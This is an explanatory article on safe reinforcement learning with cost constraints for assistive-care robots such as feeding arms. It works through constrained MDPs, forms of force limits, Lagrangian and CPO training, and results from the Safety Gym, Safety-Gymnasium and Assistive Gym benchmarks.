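# Safe reinforcement learning under stated safety constraints in assistive care

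## Safety requirements as constraints on a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that controls a robot or some other system, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to raise the score. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the agent must meet while pursuing a higher score. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as maximising performance while satisfying safety constraints, both in training and in deployment.

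Assistive care covers help with feeding, dressing, bathing, moving about the home and coping with dementia, and much of it involves touch. *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Chang, Yow and colleagues, 2025) notes that contact is unavoidable in physically assistive tasks. A feeding robot therefore cannot treat every contact with a person as a failure, as a warehouse robot can. Its safety requirement has to state how hard the robot may press, how often it may exceed that force, and whether these limits may differ from person to person.

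### One spoonful as a learning problem

*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) simulates six care tasks. In the feeding task, a robot arm holds a spoon carrying small spheres that stand for food, and must bring them to a person's mouth without spilling. The *state* is the situation at one moment: where the arm, the spoon and the person are and how they are moving. The agent observes part of the state: the position and orientation of the arm's end, the angles of its seven joints, the forces at its end, and the position and orientation of the person's head. An *action* is a small change to the seven joint angles, and the agent takes ten actions a second. An *episode* is one complete attempt, here 200 steps, or 20 seconds. After each step the simulator returns a *reward*, and the agent is trained to maximize the total over the episode. The *policy*, written π, is the rule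 the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. Here, the policy is a small neural network produced by training.

The reward in Assistive Gym has two parts. One part grows as the spoon nears the mouth and as food enters it. The other subtracts penalties for things people dislike, each with its own weight: 0.25 for fast movement of the arm, 0.05 for forces above 10 newtons near the mouth, 1.0 for spilled food, and so on. (Ten newtons is about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar.)

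A weighted sum of task reward and contact penalties can favor a rougher policy if it is fast enough. Speed does matter to the person eating. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people with mobility limitations, one of whom wanted a comfortable utensil angle, an arm that stayed low and out of sight, and fast delivery. But the penalty weight that rules out one rough policy may not rule out a faster one. In an invented example, a gentle policy earns 90 points of task reward per episode and never presses hard, while a fast policy earns 100 points and presses hard in one episode out of ten. With a penalty of w points per hard contact, the fast policy averages 100 − 0.1w, which is more than 90 for any w below 100. A designer who sets w at 150 gets the gentle policy, until training finds a still faster one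 that earns 110 points with the same rate of hard contact and so averages 95 after the penalty.

So the right weight depends on rewards that the designer knows only after training. Kushwaha and colleagues note more generally that a weighted sum of reward and costs needs tuning and does not guarantee that the policy satisfies any particular constraint. In addition to using penalties, Erickson and colleagues limited the strength of the simulated motors to make it less likely that a robot would learn to apply high forces.

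### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual remedy is to take harm out of the sum and count it separately. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of the learning problem: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and for each state and action the probabilities of the next state. The *constrained* Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a book of 1999, adds a cost c for unsafe events and a limit d. For an episode with steps 0 to T, the two totals are

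J_R(π) = E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T]

J_C(π) = E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T]

and the problem is to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. The symbol E means the average over endlessly many episodes, with all their chance variation in starting position, in the person's movements and in the agent's own random choices. If c counts hard contacts and d is 0.01, the gentle policy qualifies and the fast ones do not, however many points their speed earns. (A common training method still puts a weight on cost, the Lagrange multiplier λ, but raises it while cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.) A CMDP can carry several costs with a limit for each, e.g. one for force and one for spilled food.

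Many formulations also multiply the reward and cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor just below 1. This matters for feeding because contact comes late in the episode. With γ = 0.99, a hard contact at step 150 counts as about 0.22 of a contact. The formulas here leave out the discount.

The designer must also decide what c measures. In *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head*, San, Ravichandram and colleagues (2025) moved a spoon in and out of a simulated soft mouth. They recorded the peak contact force, which relates to sudden pain or injury, and the total force over all time steps, which relates to the discomfort of prolonged light pressure. The two measures favoured different motions. An entry angle of 110° with the spoon 50 mm deep gave the lowest peak, 2.08 newtons, while 90° at 70 mm gave the lowest total and a peak of 2.89 newtons. The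 researchers chose the motion with the lowest total, reasoning that a person would hardly notice a difference of less than one newton. A learning agent can't make that judgement and will follow whichever measure its designers specify as c.

### Four ways to state a force limit

Researchers have used several other constraints in place of J_C(π) ≤ d, and a hypothetical feeding policy shows how much they differ. Each spoonful is an episode, and its cost C is its peak force. (Costs in a CMDP add up over steps, so the designer includes the highest force so far in the state and sets each step's cost to the amount, if any, by which its force exceeds that maximum.) Out of every 100 spoonfuls, 90 peak at 2 newtons, nine at 12 newtons and one at 60 newtons. The table applies a 10-newton requirement in four forms, where f_t is the force at step t.

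| Form of the limit | Formula | Value for this policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ 10 N | 3.48 N | kept |
| Probability of violation | P(C > 10 N) ≤ 0.1 | 0.1 | kept |
| Average of the worst tenth | CVaR_0.9(C) ≤ 10 N | 16.8 N | broken |
| Every step | f_t ≤ 10 N for every t | up to 60 N | broken |

**Expected cost.** The average force is (90 × 2 + 9 × 12 + 1 × 60) / 100 = 3.48 newtons, well inside the limit, although one spoonful in a hundred hits the mouth at 60 newtons. According to Chang and colleagues, the ISO 15066 standard permits a collaborative robot to exert at most 65 newtons on a human face. *SteinGate* (2026) makes the general objection that an expected-cost limit lets a policy balance rare catastrophic failures against many safe runs. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for safe driving agents, describes some unsafe runs as inevitable under such a limit.

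A total cost also hides whether unsafe steps happened in a row. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compares two simulated paths with similar total cost. One stays in the forbidden zone for eight steps in a row, the other for at most three. At ten steps a second, the first path would leave a spoon jammed against the palate for most of a second, while the second would touch it briefly a few times. The paper proposes tracking the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps as a separate measure.

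**Probability of violation.** This constraint requires the chance of at least one unsafe step in the episode to stay at or below a stated δ. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls it a joint chance constraint because it covers all the steps together. It does not depend on severity, so the table's second row would be the same if the worst spoonful hit at 200 newtons instead of 60.

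A joint chance constraint is hard to optimise directly, so researchers often replace it with a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. The replacement is valid in one direction. The probability that something goes wrong at some step is at most the sum of the probabilities for the single steps, and that sum is the expected number of unsafe steps:

P(some step is unsafe) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

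Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps per episode at or below δ therefore keeps the probability of any unsafe step at or below δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this replacement into the cost, which adds 1 − δ/(T+1) for each unsafe step and subtracts δ/(T+1) for each safe one, with a limit of zero on the expected total. For 200 steps and δ = 0.01, the amount subtracted is 0.00005 per step, or 0.01 over an episode of safe steps. Without discounting, any policy that meets this limit also meets the probability limit, but the converse is false. A policy that presses too hard for 20 steps in one episode out of a hundred has a violation probability of exactly 0.01 but an expected 0.2 unsafe steps, twenty times the limit. The replacement excludes some policies that the original requirement allows, which may reduce success on the task.

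**Average of the worst outcomes.** Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost in the worst share of episodes. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the standard definition

CVaR_α(C) = min over u of { u + E[max(C − u, 0)] / (1 − α) }

where 1 − α is the share in question. For the worst tenth, α is 0.9, and in the spoon example the minimum falls at u = 2 newtons. Nine spoonfuls in a hundred exceed this by 10 and one by 58, so the average excess is 1.48. Dividing by 0.1 gives 14.8, and adding u gives 16.8 newtons, which is also the plain average of the ten worst spoonfuls. Severity now counts: with a worst hit of 200 newtons the figure would be 30.8. A reader should check which convention an author uses, because Eckel and colleagues let α stand for the bad share itself, so that their 0.1 corresponds to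 0.9 here.

The strictest form of safety constraint requires f_t ≤ 10 newtons at every step, with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues also list a weaker form that limits only the *average* cost at each step. Like the expected-cost limit, it permits a rare hard push because it constrains only an average.

Kushwaha and colleagues observe that designers often enforce limits that apply at every step from outside the policy, with a safety filter or shield that checks each action before the robot carries it out. For feeding, *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) describes separate force-reactive controllers for the spoon's entry and exit. Instead of software, Chang and colleagues used a printed plastic spoon holder that snaps under an impact of about 65 newtons. That figure is approximate. It comes from the only one of three parts to survive a drop from the same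 height, and the team acknowledges that the true breaking force is slightly higher.

Wachi and colleagues expect lower reward under the stricter limits. The arm also cannot fully control the force, which depends partly on how the person moves. In the simulation by San and colleagues, the force in the entry phase peaked while the mouth was closing on the spoon, and the head otherwise stayed still. A real person can cough, bite down or jerk forward, and then no choice of actions by the arm can guarantee f_t ≤ 10 newtons. Any claim of such a guarantee holds only for the movements that the designers assumed.

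### Who bears the permitted harm

Suppose a requirement allows 0.1 incidents per episode, an incident being a spoonful on which the force passes 10 newtons. Ten people use the robot and each takes ten spoonfuls. One policy presses too hard on every user one time in ten. Another policy treats nine users gently on every spoonful and hurts the tenth user every time, perhaps because it copes badly with a head tremor. The counts are

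harm spread over all users: 10 users × 10 spoonfuls × 0.1 = 10 incidents

harm concentrated on one user: 9 × 10 × 0 + 1 × 10 × 1 = 10 incidents

Ten incidents in a hundred episodes is 0.1 per episode, and both policies keep the limit exactly.

A probability limit or a CVaR limit does not separate them. If the hard contacts are equally hard, an episode drawn at random has the same one-in-ten chance of the same harm under either policy, so every figure computed from the pooled episodes comes out the same. An every-step limit forbids both. What does separate them is a limit that must hold from each starting state. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) requires

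v_C(s) ≤ d for every feasible initial state s

where v_C(s) is the expected cost of an episode that begins in s. For the user with the tremor v_C is 1, ten times the limit, and the concentrated policy fails. The policy that spreads its harm has v_C = 0.1 for everybody and passes.

This works only if the state includes whatever distinguishes the users. *Feasible Actor-Critic* also excludes infeasible starting states, those from which no policy could keep the limit, from the constraint, on the ground that trying to optimise them damages performance elsewhere. In care, this could exclude the starting state of a person with a severe tremor. The formal requirement would then not protect that person, and somebody would have to decide separately that the robot should not feed them.

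The limit applies to each episode, and an episode here is one spoonful, not one meal. Over a meal of 30 spoonfuls, a rate of 0.1 means three incidents on average and, if spoonfuls are independent, a 96% chance of at least one. Training in a CMDP also doesn't reward a policy for staying further below the limit, so an optimal policy will use the permitted roughness wherever it increases reward. Of the two policies compared earlier, the fast one presses hard in exactly one episode out of ten and earns ten points more than the gentle one, so it is the better solution under d = 0.1.

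### Safety in training and safety in use

An agent learns by trying actions, some of which may be harmful. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that robots that interact with people should never injure them while exploring, and propose constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for the problem. A limit on the finished policy does not meet this requirement because it does not cover training. Erickson and colleagues trained each policy for 50,000 episodes. If there were 0.1 incidents per episode, that much training on real people would cause 5,000 incidents before the robot entered service.

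The stronger requirement applies to every policy the agent tries during learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as J_C(π_n) ≤ d for each policy π_n selected for execution, and proves, under its assumptions, that the whole sequence satisfies the limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The limit applies to expected cost, so single episodes may still exceed d. Such guarantees are rare for expected-cost limits. Of the algorithms Wachi and colleagues list for these limits that learn by interacting with their environment, only DOPE has a theoretical guarantee during training. Nearly all of those they list for a fixed limit at every step have one.

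For the same algorithm, the cost incurred during data collection can differ widely from the cost of the policy under test. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports both on simulated locomotion tasks. Cost during data collection stayed near the permitted budget, while the cost of the policy under test fell almost to zero. The two costs are the same for methods that collect data with the policy they are improving.

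Most developers of care robots avoid the problem by training in simulation, where a hard push hurts nobody, so the safety requirement matters only for the finished policy. But the cost is then measured on a simulated person. San and colleagues' model of the mouth has no moving tongue or lips, and they had yet to check its forces against real data. If a robot keeps learning after delivery, each meal is a training episode with a real person, and safety during training matters again.

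### Success, risk and distress

A robot arm that stops ten centimetres short of the mouth stays within every force limit but does not feed the person. Evaluating a constrained policy therefore requires both its *success rate*, the share of episodes in which it completes the care task, and its *risk*, the probability or expected severity of harm. In care, evaluation also includes *distress*, the person's discomfort, fear or agitation, which researchers may simulate, observe or ask about.

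A robot can meet the other two requirements and still cause distress. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports an evaluation in which people with and without motor impairments agreed that the robot fed them safely. Several had at first felt overwhelmed or intimidated by the size of the machine, and one participant with motor impairments found a robot bigger than herself intimidating. A force sensor would not have detected any of this. San and colleagues define comfort as low contact force, which is reasonable for choosing a spoon angle but does not account for fear. Users in the study by Belkhale and colleagues preferred a method that balanced comfort with the amount of food per bite to one that maximised comfort alone.

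A *training run* is one training of a policy from one random starting point, or *seed*. The seed fixes, for example, the neural network's initial values and the order of the simulated people. Repeated runs of the same algorithm on the same task produce different policies of varying quality. Erickson and colleagues ran each training three times and kept the policy with the highest reward, so their test results describe the best of three runs rather than what a fourth would probably produce.

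A *confidence interval* is a range computed from data by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, commonly 95%. If a policy causes 10 incidents in 100 test episodes, the 95% interval for its true incident rate runs from roughly 5% to 18%. The observed rate equals a limit of 0.1, but the data are compatible with a true rate well below that limit or more than 50% above it. More test episodes narrow the range for this policy but give no information about the policy that the next training run would produce.

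## Safety Gym: training an agent under a cost limit

In November 2019 the AI company OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for training agents under a cost limit. In these tasks, a robot moves around a cluttered floor and must avoid the obstacles. None of the tasks involves care, but Ray and colleagues used Safety Gym to compare the main training methods for constrained problems, and researchers were still using those methods as baselines in 2026.

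### Robots, tasks and a separate cost

Safety Gym has three robots. Point slides on a plane with one motor for turning and one for driving, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls per leg. Each robot can attempt three tasks: reaching a marked spot, pressing a lit button, or pushing a box to a marked spot. After each success the simulator sets a new target, and the episode continues to 1,000 steps, so the *return* (the total reward of an episode) mostly reflects how many targets the robot reached.

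The clutter consists of danger zones painted on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and buttons that the robot should not press. Eighteen environments have constraints, with two levels of clutter density, and another nine have none. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a path.

The simulator reports a cost at every step, separate from the reward. In the experiments by Ray and colleagues, the cost was 1 if the robot did anything unsafe at that step and 0 otherwise, so brushing a vase counted as much as hitting a gremlin. They set the limit d at 25 per episode, which permits unsafe behavior in 2.5% of the steps. At the same rate, a 200-step feeding episode could include five steps of excessive force. The benchmark has no fixed limit because its designers think whoever builds the system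 should choose one.

The Safety Gym experiments also measured the *cost rate*, the average cost per step over all of training. A ten-million-step training run that stayed exactly at the cost limit would include 250,000 unsafe steps.

### Why a fixed penalty misses the limit

OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), compared constrained training to adjusting a self-driving car's fine for collisions until the car meets an acceptable collision rate.

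A small invented example shows why a fixed fine cannot do the same. A robot performs one action per episode. The fast action earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of 1, the gentle action earns 6 and has a cost of 0, and the limit d is 0.2. If p is the probability that the policy takes the fast action, then

J_R = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

J_C = p

The limit requires p ≤ 0.2, and reward grows with p. The best permitted policy therefore takes the fast action 20% of the time, for an average reward of 6.8.

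If a fixed penalty w on cost replaces the limit, the agent maximises 6 + (4 − w)p. The best choice is p = 1 (always fast) for any w below 4 and p = 0 (always gentle) for any w above 4. When w is exactly 4, every value of p scores the same, so no fixed penalty makes the constrained optimum, p = 0.2, the unique best choice.

The same jump occurs in real training. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. The robot earned reward but incurred very high costs when the penalty was 1, while under a penalty of 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

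### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method turns the penalty into a variable, λ, that training adjusts. It starts from a function that combines reward and constraint:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Take any policy and ask which λ makes L smallest. If the policy exceeds the limit, J_C − d is positive, and a larger λ always lowers L, without end. If the policy keeps the limit, J_C − d is zero or negative, and the smallest L is simply J_R, which λ = 0 achieves. So a policy that maximises this smallest value has to keep the limit, and among the policies that do, it has the highest reward. This is the original constrained problem in another form:

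max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

The next step is to swap the order and find the λ that minimises the best achievable L. In the example, the best achievable L is 10 − 0.8λ when λ is below 4 (always fast) and 6 + 0.2λ when λ is above 4 (always gentle). The first expression falls as λ grows and the second rises, so the minimum lies at λ = 4, where both equal 6.8. This is also the reward of the constrained optimum, so the swap does not change the optimal value in this example.

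It remains to find this λ by small steps. The slope of L with respect to λ is d − J_C. Moving against the slope with step size η gives λ + η(J_C − d), and since λ may not be negative, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

In each training iteration, the agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, averages their costs to estimate J_C, updates λ, and then updates the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.

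Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can perform the last step. Ray and colleagues used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). TRPO limits how far the policy's action probabilities may move in one update, because a large change can ruin a neural network policy. PPO has the same purpose and is simpler to program. The versions with the multiplier added are called TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian.

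### Why cost swings around the limit

Suppose in the example λ starts at 0, η is 0.3, and the agent finds the best policy for the current λ in every round. While λ is below 4, the agent always takes the fast action, so the cost is 1 and λ rises by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 a round. After 17 rounds λ is 4.08 and the agent switches to the gentle action. The cost drops to 0 and λ falls by 0.06 a round. Once λ falls below 4, one fast round raises it to 4.20, four gentle rounds bring it back to 3.96, and the cycle repeats.

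One round in five is fast, so the average over many rounds is the correct 20%. But no policy in the sequence mixes the two actions, so a designer who stops training gets either a policy that is always gentle or one that is always fast and incurs five times the permitted cost.

In practice each round changes the policy only a little, so the policy and the penalty oscillate smoothly instead of jumping. The probability p of the fast action rises while λ is below 4 and falls while λ is above 4, and λ rises whenever p is above 0.2. At the start λ is small, so p climbs well past 0.2 before λ reaches 4. Then p starts to fall, but λ keeps growing until p is back to 0.2. At that point λ is at its peak, so p keeps falling. Cost and penalty oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, like the position and speed of a pendulum. With p itself as the trainable parameter, the equations in this example are those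 of a pendulum without friction, so the oscillations do not die out by themselves.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw such oscillation, or an overshoot that settled slowly, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. They explained it in the terms of control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, and a controller that reacts only to such a sum (an *integral* controller) responds late. Their remedy adds two terms:

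λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·D)

Here I is the running sum, which may not fall below zero, and D is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if cost fell. The K's are constants that the designer chooses. The first term responds immediately to the current violation and acts like friction on the pendulum. The last term raises the penalty while cost is rising, even before it reaches the limit.

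In a task where Doggo presses buttons, the first term damped the oscillation at all four cost limits tested, and the last term removed the overshoot. Making the old update faster also removed the oscillation, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

The designer still has to choose the K's, and the right values depend on the scale of the reward. If the rewards in the example were 100 and 60, the critical λ would be 40, and an update tuned for 4 would take ten times as long to reach it. Stooke and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling the cost term so that reward and cost influence the policy equally when λ is 1. With this rescaling, training on one Point task was almost unchanged when they multiplied or divided all rewards by ten.

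Even so, the multiplier does not guarantee that the agent stays within the cost limit. Proofs that the Lagrangian method reaches a good policy assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing the method with a hard safety filter and notes that physical systems often need separate safeguards both in training and in use.

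### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues published two years before Safety Gym, is designed to keep *every* policy in training near or below the limit. It builds on TRPO, whose *trust region* is the set of policies close enough to the current policy that estimates from its episodes remain roughly valid. TRPO measures closeness by average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ. CPO looks for the best policy in this region that also meets the cost limit.

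Solving that problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so CPO solves a simplified version. Let Δ be the change in the network's weights. Then CPO chooses the Δ that

maximises g·Δ

subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0

and ½ Δᵀ H Δ ≤ δ

The vector g holds the estimated slope of the reward with respect to each weight, and b holds the same for the cost. The current distance from the limit is c = J_C − d. The matrix H converts a change in weights into an approximate divergence, and δ is the size of the trust region.

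CPO then checks the proposed step against sampled estimates of cost and divergence, and shortens it until it satisfies the limits on both. If no step in the trust region can meet the cost limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which lowers cost as much as possible without regard to reward. CPO also recomputes its multipliers at each update, so they do not lag behind the cost as λ does.

The agent can exceed the cost limit when its cost estimates are wrong. The simplest error comes from using a linear approximation of the cost. Suppose a feeding arm moves at speed v, its expected cost is v², and the limit is 0.2. At v = 0.2, the cost is 0.04 and the slope is 0.4, so the linear estimate reaches the limit at v = 0.6, where the true cost is 0.36. The trust region guards against this error by forbidding such a long step. From v = 0.4, the linear estimate permits a shorter step to v = 0.45, where the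 true cost is 0.2025, slightly over the limit. The test on sampled costs can still detect this excess.

That test is also limited because it uses only situations that the old policy encountered. Suppose the old feeding policy moves so slowly that the mouth is always wide open when the spoon arrives. With a faster policy, the spoon would arrive while the mouth is still opening. The recorded episodes contain no such moment, so the faster policy looks harmless until the robot uses it.

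A batch can also miss rare contacts by chance. In Safety Gym, a batch for Point or Car holds 30 episodes. If a policy caused one hard contact per hundred episodes, about 74% of such batches would contain none (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74), and their estimated cost would be zero.

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the damage. If CPO solved its trust-region problem exactly, before the simplification, the next policy would satisfy

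J_C ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest difference, over all states, that one action chosen by the new policy instead of the old makes to expected future cost, and γ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 the permitted excess is 1,400ε. Yet a cost of at most 1 per step can add up to no more than 100 under that discount. For those values the bound says something only if ε is below about 0.07.

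The results of the 2017 experiments looked much better than the bound. On running and gathering tasks, CPO held cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method overshot or undershot it. In one case the Lagrangian agent kept its cost acceptable until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and the penalty could not rise fast enough. But in most of these experiments the researchers gave both methods a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned prediction of whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. They found that CPO nearly met the limit without the margin too.

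### The comparison of 2019

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 constrained environments, with three training runs each. They divided the results by those of unconstrained PPO, so PPO scores 1 throughout. In the table, "violation" is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit, divided by how far PPO's cost exceeds it. The last two columns cover only the six Doggo environments.

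| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate in training | Return, Doggo | Violation, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97% or 98% of the excess cost. CPO removed about 41%, and on Doggo it exceeded the cost limit by more than unconstrained PPO did. CPO earned far more reward than either Lagrangian method, but the researchers ranked every agent that broke the limit below every agent that kept it. The Lagrangian methods therefore ranked higher, and OpenAI described them as "surprisingly better than CPO, overturning a previous result in the field". Joshua Achiam co-wrote both the CPO paper and the Safety Gym paper.

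Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to approximation error and inferred that their environments were harder than those used in 2017. They had also left out the learned safety margin, which may have contributed. Another possible reason is that λ is built up over many batches, so chance errors tend to cancel, whereas CPO relies on the latest batch. The researchers tuned all the algorithms by hand and cautioned that the results do not show each algorithm's best possible performance.

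Under the cost limit, the two Lagrangian methods achieved a quarter to a third of the return of unconstrained PPO, and almost no return on Doggo. Unconstrained training taught Doggo to walk to its targets, and Lagrangian training worked for the simpler Point robot in several environments. But none of the algorithms taught Doggo to do its task within the limit, a failure that a low violation score alone would not reveal.

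### When the cost is an injury

If a cost of 1 in the fast-or-gentle example stands for an injury, the best policy under the limit injures somebody in 20% of episodes. The gentle action injures nobody and is available in every episode. Always choosing it would lower the average reward only from 6.8 to 6.

An expected-cost limit above zero therefore suits things the person would accept some of, such as spilled food, a longer meal or a light touch of the spoon on the lip. For injuries, the designer should remove the fast action or set d to 0. A fixed penalty would also work in this example, because any penalty above 4 gives the gentle policy. It cannot produce the 20% mixture, but nobody wants that mixture when the cost is an injury. The designer still has to guess the threshold, and guessing too high can stop the agent from earning reward, as happened with the four-legged robot at a penalty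 of 5.

Setting d to 0 has a similar danger, because few actions that touch a person are free of risk. Suppose that the gentle action injures someone once in a hundred episodes, and that the robot can also do nothing, for a reward and a cost of 0. Then only doing nothing satisfies the limit. The Lagrangian update becomes λ ← λ + ηJ_C. Since J_C is never negative, λ never decreases, and it grows with every injury in the training data. Once λ passes 600, the gentle action is worth less than 6 − 600 × 0.01 = 0, and the agent learns to leave the person unfed. Going hungry is also a harm, but it adds to the cost only if the designer includes it.

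### Safety-Gymnasium and the zero-cost limit

Safety Gym depended on a software link to its physics simulator that received no updates after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark without that link. They added robots, tasks with speed limits, tasks solved from camera images, and tasks for several agents, including a pair of robotic hands. They also released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, which they ran in 54 environments. They adjusted the Point and Car robots to stop them wobbling, so the new scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2019.

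The method families of 2019 are still recognisable in *CSPO* (2026), which proposes its own algorithm and sorts earlier ones into Lagrangian methods, Lagrangian variants with an added quadratic penalty, plain penalty methods and trust-region methods such as CPO.

Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026), in *SB-TRPO*, examine how such methods behave when the limit d is 0. They argue that a limit of 25 makes no sense where any violation is a catastrophe, such as when robots work near people. With d at 0, Lagrangian multipliers can only grow, as in the feeding example. CPO tends to take recovery steps that ignore reward for as long as its policy has any cost, which produces a cautious policy that achieves little. Improving that policy would usually require a small, temporary increase in cost, which CPO forbids.

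Their algorithm, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), requires each update to make *some* progress on cost instead of reaching the limit at once. It computes two steps inside the trust region, Δ_r, which is best for reward, and Δ_c, which lowers cost the most, and blends them:

Δ = (1 − μ)Δ_r + μΔ_c

The weight μ is the smallest that achieves a fixed share β of the greatest possible cost reduction. Suppose Δ_c would lower cost by 2 and Δ_r would raise it by 1. With β at 0.75, the value used in the experiments, the blend has to lower cost by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. That gives μ = (1 + 1.5)/(1 + 2) ≈ 0.83, and the remaining weight of about 0.17 goes to Δ_r, which improves reward. With β = 1, the rule is the same as CPO's.

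Kanwar and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with 11 earlier algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with d = 0 and five training runs each. They report the share of episodes with no violation and a "safe reward", which is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as 0. The table gives both measures for four of the tasks. In Car Circle, a wheeled robot drives round a circle without leaving a safe zone, and in Hopper Velocity, a one-legged robot runs under a speed limit.

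| Algorithm | Point Goal | Point Button | Car Circle | Hopper Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 / 68% | 0.9 / 47% | 7.5 / 99% | 860 / 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.3 / 47% | 0.58 / 18% | 7.5 / 86% | 510 / 58% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 / 79% | −0.44 / 62% | 11 / 81% | 72 / 60% |
| CPO | −1.3 / 86% | −2.4 / 76% | 0.96 / 99% | 880 / 100% |

In Point Goal and Point Button, CPO has the fewest unsafe episodes but a negative reward, which can happen when a robot moves away from its target. SB-TRPO completes some of the task but has more unsafe episodes. Kanwar and colleagues conclude that only their method consistently achieves the best practical balance of safety and task performance. That is fair for the cluttered navigation tasks but too strong for Hopper Velocity, where CPO did as well and FOCOPS, another earlier algorithm, reached a reward of 970 with an unsafe episode rate that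 rounds to 0%.

SB-TRPO also differs from the other algorithms because it doesn't use *critics*, extra neural networks that estimate future reward and cost. It uses the total reward and cost of recorded episodes instead. Adding critics raised its return in Point Goal from 2.4 to 5.0 and its cost from 18 to 25. Part of its safety on that task therefore comes from leaving critics out, although removing them from CPO had no clear effect.

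The requirement was zero violations, but SB-TRPO met it in only 68% of Point Goal episodes. Its average cost across all episodes was 18, which would have met the 2019 limit of 25, but the episodes with violations must have averaged about 56. Kanwar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee safety on the hardest tasks, and they do not consider it ready for direct use where safety is critical.

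Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, also replace the jump to the limit with gradual progress, but they divide the update differently. The algorithm first computes an improved policy that is guaranteed to lie closer to the set of policies that keep the limits, without regard to what the neural network can represent. It then trains the network to imitate that policy. According to Mattick and colleagues, this makes early learning more stable, when the policy has no information yet about where the limits lie. They prove that such updates converge to the safe set and report that even the simplest algorithm of the family matches or outperforms highly tuned earlier methods. However, policies may still break the limit before training converges, and a network that imitates a safe policy imperfectly can reintroduce some violations.

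## Assistive Gym and later simulators of feeding, bathing and dressing

Assistive Gym simulates a person in detail but represents safety only through penalties in the reward. A policy trained on this reward with PPO is the usual unconstrained baseline for care tasks. Safety Gym, from the same year, counts unsafe steps separately from the reward, but its tasks don't include a person.

### The tasks and the simulated person

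Besides feeding, Assistive Gym has five tasks. In drinking, the robot tips small spheres, which represent water, from a cup into the person's mouth. In itch scratching, it rubs a random spot on the right arm. In bed bathing, it wipes off markers spaced three centimetres apart on the arm of a person lying down. In dressing, it pulls the sleeve of a hospital gown up the left arm, and in arm manipulation it lifts an arm that hangs off the bed and lays it beside the torso. Four commercial robots can attempt each task: PR2, Jaco, Baxter and Sawyer.

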